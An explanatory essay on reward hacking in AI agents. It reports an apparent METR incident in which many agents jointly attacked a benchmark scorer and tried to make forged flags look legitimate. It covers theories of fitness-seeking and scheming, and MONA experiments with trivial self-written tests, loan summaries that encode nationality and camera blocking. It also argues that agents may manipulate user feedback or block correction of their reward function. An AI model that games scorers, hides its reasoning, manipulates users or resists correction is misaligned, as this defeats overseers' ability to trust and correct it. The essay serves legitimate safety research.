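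In each task, an agent had to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it has broken into the target program. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and many of the agents that began looking for a way to cheat had been given one of these. Within hours, the group worked out how to produce valid flags without solving the tasks.

The agents could have passed by submitting those flags. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained a flag as well as whether it was right. They therefore tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to make a cheat look legitimate, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never turned on the check for how flags were obtained.

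METR had an AI system classify the reasons in the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

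About 60% of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or earlier attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. It notes that the two motives are hard to tell apart, because records of earlier attempts could also contain clues about scoring. Many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

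Some agents also volunteered to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, so that the group could learn how the scorer would react. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

### Is reward what the agent is after?

Coding agents that pass the test but fail the task may not want a high score. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning does not normally produce reward optimisers. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting the reward.

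His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. When the reward comes, the robot's network has been processing rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens the computations that led it to pick up the rubbish. If the robot later learns that the button delivers the reward, nothing in its training has strengthened a tendency to go for the button. A robot that cares about rubbish might even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to care about buttons instead.

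Turner anticipates two objections. The first is that some learning methods provably end up with whatever policy earns the most reward. He answers that those proofs require the agent to explore everything, which a real agent won't do, just as a sensible person won't try every drug to find out which is the most rewarding. The second is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. He answers that it selects equally for whatever goes along with reward, such as a tidy room. Evolution, for example, selected for reproduction, but people ended up wanting many other things.

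Several researchers disagreed in the comments. Paul Christiano expects that once an agent understands the world well enough, choosing whatever will lead to reward will outperform trying to complete the task. Training would then favour reward-seeking over time. Lukas Finnveden added that Turner's argument is weaker when the reward always differs slightly from every other goal the agent might have. For example, an agent trained on human ratings could nearly always do a little better by working out what the rater will like.

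Steve Byrnes takes a position in between. If reward and task completion coincide in the first examples, the agent may come to want either one, or both. A capable agent that already wants to complete tasks may then avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Byrnes says only that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise its reward. Turner accepts that agents may value reward to some extent, but doubts that it will be their main motive. He also limits his argument to methods that adjust the policy directly, without first building a model of the world.

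Christiano's and Finnveden's objections are especially strong when agents are trained on test suites. On the hard task in the earlier calculation, an agent devoted to honest work passes 20% of the time, while one devoted to passing the tests always succeeds. An agent that cares about the task earns less reward whenever the suite has a loophole.

Yet hacking by itself doesn't refute Turner, because rewarding hacks would strengthen the habit of hacking whether or not the agent ever represents reward as a goal. METR's 2025 account of o3 also explains hacking by past reward. The model receives no reward for its scores in METR's evaluations, so METR takes the cheating as a sign of what earned reward in training.

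### Other aims that training would favour

Redwood Research's essay widens the question. Training and testing together decide which tendencies will control an AI once its developer puts it to use. An agent that aims at being selected in this way, or at something that leads closely to it, is what the essay calls a fitness-seeker. Wanting reward is only one version:

- A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants a high reward for the whole of the current attempt.
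- A *return-on-the-action seeker* wants each single action to be followed by as much reward as possible, and doesn't care about the attempt as a whole.
- An *influence-seeker* wants to be the system that does the work after deployment, even if that means giving up reward now.

The first two behave identically when the only reward is a test result at the end, since every action then leads to the same reward. They can differ when the developer also judges the steps separately.

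The essay contrasts all three with schemers, which seek selection only as a means to some long-term goal of their own, and with agents that have merely learned a set of tricks. An agent that lists expected answers out of habit is hacking the reward, but it isn't a fitness-seeker.

In its essay, Redwood Research considers fitness-seeking plausible because one simple goal covers every task, and because the agent doesn't need the extra reasoning that leads a schemer from its long-term goal to good behaviour in training. Redwood offers this as an argument about what training might favour, and stresses that it is far from certain. Redwood also expects real agents to have mixed motives.

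### Observations that would tell the aims apart

More results from the usual tests can't settle the matter, because all these agents would score well. The essay proposes what it calls an honest test, in which the developer truthfully offers the agent full control over its own reward inside an isolated system and watches whether the agent sets that reward to the maximum. The table combines the essay's predictions with what Turner's argument implies for the first row. The last column covers an agent assigned to check the work of another copy of itself.

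| What the agent is after | Takes an honest offer of maximum reward? | Reports a copy that misbehaves? |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | No | Yes, if that is its task |
| Reward on the current attempt | Yes | Probably, since reporting earns reward |
| Influence after deployment | No, because developers might then replace it | Perhaps not, because they might replace both |
| A long-term goal of its own | No, for the same reason | Probably not |

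If an agent takes the offer, developers learn a good deal about it. An agent that refuses might be trustworthy, or it might be protecting its position. It might also be a reward-seeker that doesn't believe the offer, since developers regularly test models with invented situations. Training an agent to refuse would spoil the test, because a reward-seeker could learn to treat such offers as tricks. According to the essay, developers who keep removing the motives they can see may end up with influence-seekers or schemers, which are the hardest to detect.

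A new kind of scoring would help to distinguish habits from aims. An agent with a fixed set of tricks should fail when none of them applies, while one that pursues a high score should investigate the new scorer and invent a new approach. The agents in July did the latter. They planned around a check they had only read about and even tried to deceive it, which is hard to explain as repeating a few rewarded tricks.

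Their sacrifices are harder to reconcile with a pure desire for reward on the current attempt. The volunteer quoted above thought it had little left to lose, which may have been true for an agent with an impossible task. But METR also found agents that shared discoveries with no evident benefit to their own tasks, and described this as altruism or as a duty to the group. Training that rewards several agents for a joint result could have produced such behaviour, because helping the others would have raised an agent's own reward. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

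The agents also showed little sign of seeking influence after deployment. An agent seeking influence would try hard to keep people from noticing an attack, but these agents put most of their effort into deceiving an automated scorer and rarely considered how to avoid human attention. They did not try to disguise their chains of thought, even from the scorer. METR suggests that they may have learned from training that scorers don't check them, because OpenAI tries not to train on the chain of thought. If so, the agents hid only what had affected their reward in the past, roughly as Turner's account of learned habits would predict.

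All of this evidence about motives comes from what the agents wrote while they worked. It calls for caution because AISI's models often cheated without writing anything about it. An honest test doesn't depend on the agent's own account, but it requires the agent to believe the developer.

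## Three proposals for training agents towards distant goals

Monitoring catches a hack only after an agent has tried it, and testing can reveal an agent's aims only after training has shaped them. Three proposals would instead give agents less to gain from hacking. The first stops training from crediting an action with later rewards. The second lets users keep changing the reward. The third has an agent judge every plan using its current reward function.

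### Approving one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It targets what they call multi-step reward hacks, which are unwanted strategies that need at least two steps to get a high return, with no single step being enough. For example, an agent might write an easy test now in order to pass it later.

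Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each action with all the reward that follows. MONA credits an action only with what it earns immediately. To keep the agent from becoming uselessly short-sighted, an overseer (a person or another model) adds a score for how much the action seems likely to help later on. In state s, the agent learns to choose the action a with the highest

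r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's approval. The overseer has to judge the action without seeing where it actually leads.

The three-state example shows why this can work. In it, an agent has to pass through an unpleasant state, the means, to reach a rewarding one, the end. The common state, the means and the end have values of 0, 97.06 and 99.03. If the overseer's approval score for an action is the expected value of the next state, trying to leave the common state scores 0.97 and staying there scores 0. At the means, moving on scores 99.03 and staying scores 97.06. An agent that always picks the higher-scoring action completes the cycle and earns the best possible average.

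Ordinary reinforcement learning would add up the same approvals over the long run, so the agent would get stuck at the means again, because staying there collects 97.06 per step and a full cycle averages only 1.92. MONA doesn't add the approvals together, so unlike potential-based shaping, it doesn't have to subtract the value of the state the agent leaves.

The overseer's estimates still have to be accurate, because the means and the end differ so little in value that overrating the means by 3% would keep the agent at the means.

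Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, MONA finds the best policy. If approval reflects an expert's policy instead, the agent does at least as well as the expert. For example, an expert rat might always turn left in the maze for 1 pellet, but go on to the 3 pellets if someone put it in the first chamber on the right. With γ = 0.9, it would value that chamber at 2.7. An agent guided by the expert's estimates would turn right, although the expert never does.

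They also describe the agent's incentives with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity X exactly when a path of arrows leads from its action, through X, to something it tries to maximise. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward. Under MONA, they stop at the current reward and the current approval. The agent therefore gains nothing by preparing a later hack, but it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

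### Easy tests, biased loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the first, a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for passing the tests also counted towards writing them.

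After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write trivial tests. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. The ordinary agent scored higher on the tests it had written, but the MONA agent scored higher on better tests that the researchers had kept out of training. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they think this instruction affected what it tried during training.

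The second task was to decide on loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model first wrote a summary, which a monitor checked for references to nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

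The ordinary agent did better than that, and the monitor rarely flagged anything. The agent had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants, who should be accepted according to the data, than for English ones. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent's score was close to 0.4 and did not change after the swap.

The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. A developer could therefore get hidden reasoning without training against a monitor.

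The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole. Each box that goes into the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. The designers want the agent to push in one box, and a camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. But an agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Approval came from the value function of a policy that behaves as intended. MONA agents did not learn the hack, while agents that optimised over enough steps did.

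*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact rates from data the original team released. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of runs and did the intended task in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never hacked and did the intended task in 99.9%. Heath did not repeat the training behind these figures, so they are not an independent replication.

The original team also started MONA training from a policy that always hacked, and the agent unlearned the hack. This is evidence that MONA changes what the agent gains from hacking, and doesn't only keep it from discovering the hack.

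A perfect overseer is available in a grid this small, but not in most real tasks. Heath therefore replaced it with two small models trained on examples, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict hacking. Approval was the difference between their predictions. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails at everything has little opportunity to hack, so this result is weak evidence about whether a learned overseer is safe.

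### What the overseer may look at

Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve approval on the loan task by checking what an action leads to. They gave each summary to a separate copy of the model that they did not train, let it make the decision, and used the result as approval for the summary. Hacking returned, as the agent learned to write summaries whose tone pushed the other copy towards the decision that matched the applicant's nationality.

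They therefore rank ways of giving approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. This is very restrictive, so they expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action will be to the agent. The overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and lead the overseer to approve a hack that nobody had explained. The method that depends most on outcomes is to run the whole plan in the real world and reward the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

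This advice conflicts with the remedy that Liang and colleagues tested on shopping assistants, in which raters saw simulated consequences before judging. Farquhar and colleagues would rather have overseers rely on foresight and deal with sycophancy by other means. Hindsight helps raters catch answers that sounded better than they were, which MONA can't do. But it also rewards an agent for arranging consequences that look good, which is the fault MONA addresses. An agent that advises someone over many steps could have both faults.

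### What MONA gives up

MONA gives an agent no incentive to learn a plan whose merit the overseer can't foresee. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer judging that move in advance would probably have rejected it. Go has an exact reward, so rejecting the move would have made AlphaGo play worse with no benefit in return. When the reward is faulty, a plan the overseer doesn't understand may be brilliant or may exploit the fault, and MONA discourages both kinds.

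The method also does not prevent single-step hacks. Some agents in the programming task wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test, although a penalty for long code made this a poor strategy. Each step must be small enough for developers to evaluate and too small to do unacceptable damage. Developers can improve performance by training agents to look a few steps ahead, but this again rewards short hacks. In a version of Camera Dropbox where blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could safely look further ahead, but a developer will not usually know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

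In *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that every step of a harmful plan might happen to look best to the overseer. An agent that has picked up a goal of its own might also take a single step that commits it to a long plan. Training would not have rewarded this, but the method does not rule it out.

One reader asked whether a computer-using agent would just learn actions that impress its overseer but achieve nothing. The reply was that an overseer who wrongly approved of clicking on a restaurant's menu could approve of going back at the next step, so the agent would be inefficient but not useless. The overseer could also safely see the immediate result of each click. This is reassuring for ordinary errands, where mistakes are visible and reversible, but less so for work that an overseer finds hard to follow.

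Farquhar and colleagues recommend better monitoring, rather than MONA, as the first step for today's systems. They present MONA as preparation for agents whose strategies people can't evaluate. They make an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all.

### Rewards that users adjust

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton want agents to find the plans that MONA would exclude. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that an agent can't discover strategies its human raters fail to appreciate if it learns only from their judgements. They propose rewards based on measured consequences, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. The user could still steer the agent, because the reward would adapt in four stages:

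1. The user states a goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network, which takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the world, combines relevant measurements into a single reward.
3. The agent learns to maximise that reward, possibly over months or years.
4. The user reports how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts the network so that its rewards lead to more satisfaction.

This resembles the outer process that Gupta and colleagues used to adjust a designer's bonus, with user satisfaction in place of the true reward. Silver and Sutton compare it to the way people revise the goals they set each other when they notice someone gaming those goals. If a factory agent made too many paperclips, people would become concerned, and the system would change the agent's reward before the agent used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this does not guarantee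 perfect alignment, and they aim instead to correct misalignment in time.

Suppose the reward is the number of steps on a fitness tracker, in thousands, plus a weight times the hours of sleep.

| Plan for a day | Steps counted (thousands) | Hours of sleep | Reward (sleep weight 1) | Reward (sleep weight 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate exercise | 8 | 7 | 15 | 43 |
| Exercise late into the night | 20 | 4 | 24 | 40 |
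| Tracker attached to a paint shaker | 30 | 7 | 37 | 65 |

If the agent knows only the first two plans, it will start by keeping the user up late. The user complains, the system raises the sleep weight to 5, and moderate exercise then scores highest, as intended. But once the agent discovers the paint shaker, no sleep weight will help, because that plan gives the user as much sleep as moderate exercise and a higher step count. The system could stop counting steps, but then the agent would have no reason to encourage walking. The system needs another measurement, such as heart rate, to distinguish walking from the paint shaker.

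The paint shaker comes from Steven Byrnes, whose comments on Turner's argument appeared in the last section. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes argues that adjusting the combination of rewards can't help if every available combination rewards something dangerous. A sufficiently capable agent could raise its fitness reward by forcing the user to exercise, and its reward for the user's Spanish exam results by bribing the examiner. If feedback or signs of happiness count towards the reward, the agent gains by pressuring or altering people to produce them.

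The causal criterion shows why the adjustable reward creates this incentive. A path runs from the agent's action to the user's feedback, then to the later reward function, and then to the later rewards that the agent optimises. The agent therefore benefits if the user accepts a reward that is easy to earn. The flattering GPT-4o update was probably a mild example.

Byrnes accepts that developers can usually fix a misbehaving agent by switching it off, changing the reward and trying again. He argues that this stops working once an agent can foresee the intervention and plan around it, perhaps by appearing to behave well until nobody can switch it off.

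Silver had discussed this kind of danger on a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes. He said that an agent whose overall goal was to support human well-being would respond to signs of distress by changing what it optimised. He did not claim to have the answers and said making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that distress signals are another measurement the agent can manipulate. Silver's answer would work if the agent cared about the distress itself instead of the signal, but the proposal includes no method for training it to do so.

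Byrnes's argument is strong for the rewards he examines, but he has not proved that every reward fails. He also says that the proposal is vague and that he may have misread how its two levels fit together. Weak agents also have an incentive to influence feedback, though they have fewer ways to act on it and users have more chances to notice. His expectations for current systems were, if anything, too optimistic. In 2025 he tentatively expected companies to fix the dishonesty of models like o3 very soon without new ideas, yet every model in AISI's 2026 tests still tried to cheat.

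Rewarding only short-term results would weaken the incentive to manipulate people, but Byrnes points out that it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. He considers MONA too limiting for the same reason, and agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably need long-term goals.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

People sometimes change their own rewards on purpose. Byrnes mentions alcoholics who take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. They judge their future drinking by what they value now, not by how rewarding it would be at the time. An agent that judged its plans this way would have no reason to give itself an easier reward.

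In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out when tampering helps an agent maximise its objective. They distinguish tampering with the reward function, which turns information into a reward, from tampering with the information itself. A robot rewarded for each parcel it delivers would do the first by rewriting the program that calculates its reward, and the second by scanning the same parcel twice.

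Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers and can deliver ten an hour for ten hours. It could also spend the first hour rewriting the reward program to give it 1,000 an hour for doing nothing.

| Plan | Parcels delivered | Reward the robot would receive | Score under the present function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver for ten hours | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rewrite the program, then do nothing | 0 | 9,000 | 0 |

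A robot that maximises the reward it will receive rewrites its reward program. In the diagram, the robot's action affects the later reward function, which affects the later reward. A robot that scores both futures with its present reward function delivers parcels instead, because rewriting the program later doesn't change the function it uses to score the plan now.

A further change is needed to stop the robot from scanning the same parcel repeatedly, because a plan to scan one parcel a hundred times still scores 100 if the present reward function counts scans. The robot would have to apply the function to its own prediction of how many parcels will reach their destinations. Everitt and colleagues conclude that designers can combine principles against each kind of tampering so that the agent has no reason to do either. In practice, the designer has to connect the reward function to the part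 of the agent's model that represents delivered parcels, which is hard if the model is a large neural network.

*Embedded Agency*, a series of essays by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant about agents that are part of the world they act on, discusses a closely related design, Daniel Dewey's observation-utility agent. This agent predicts what it would observe under each plan and scores those observations with its current utility function, so it has no reason to replace that function with one that is easier to satisfy. But if the function scores only what its camera shows, the agent may still gain by putting a picture in front of the lens.

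None of this improves a reward function that is wrong. The rat farmers of Hanoi collected the bounty under the rules as written, so judging their plans by those rules would not have stopped them. A coding agent that listed expected answers would also keep its full score.

The design can even make a wrong function harder to correct. Suppose the robot's function also gives it credit for parcels it breaks, and after the first hour its owners will replace that function with one that gives credit only for intact parcels. The robot would then work more carefully and deliver six parcels an hour. Instead, it could use the first hour to block the replacement. The table gives each plan's score under the present function.

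| Plan | If the robot expects to follow the new function | If it plans as though the function will never change |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver from the start and accept the correction | 10 + 9 × 6 = 64 | 100 |
| Spend the first hour blocking the correction | 9 × 10 = 90 | 90 |

A robot that correctly predicts its own future behaviour blocks the correction. It predicts that its later reward function will affect its later actions, and through them the number of parcels, so it has an incentive to preserve the function. A robot that ignores the coming change has no such incentive. It accepts the correction only because it is wrong about what it will do next, and it may start jobs that it will abandon once corrected. It also has no reason to take care of the equipment that delivers corrections.

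The argument applies to agents that predict outcomes and consult a reward function when they plan. Many coding agents don't work this way. If such a coding agent replaces the scorer and is trained on the false score, it will learn to tamper more, whatever reward function the developer intended. For these agents, the nearest equivalent is to calculate the reward with a copy of the scorer that the agent can't reach.

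### Three different demands on people

| Proposal | What it asks of people | Fault it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONA | To judge each step well before seeing the outcome | Reward for setting up a later hack | The agent misleads the overseer, or misses good plans that nobody foresees |
| User-adjusted rewards | To notice harm and keep giving honest feedback | Measured rewards that users can see are wrong | The agent influences the feedback |
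| Present reward function | To supply a good function that refers to the world and not to a sensor | Reward for tampering | The function is wrong, and the agent may resist correction |

The evidence for the three proposals is also uneven. MONA has been tested experimentally, but the language models took only two steps and the longer task was a toy problem. Silver and Sutton sketch their proposal but report no experiment. The case for using the present reward function is mainly a causal argument about idealised planners.

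Some of the proposals would also interfere with each other. Silver and Sutton's system relies on users being able to change the reward, but an agent that judges plans by its current reward function and foresees the change has a reason to stop them. MONA would remove that reason, since blocking a change earns nothing in the current step unless the overseer approves of the blocking. But it would also prevent the agent from finding strategies that people don't yet understand, which Silver and Sutton hope to gain.
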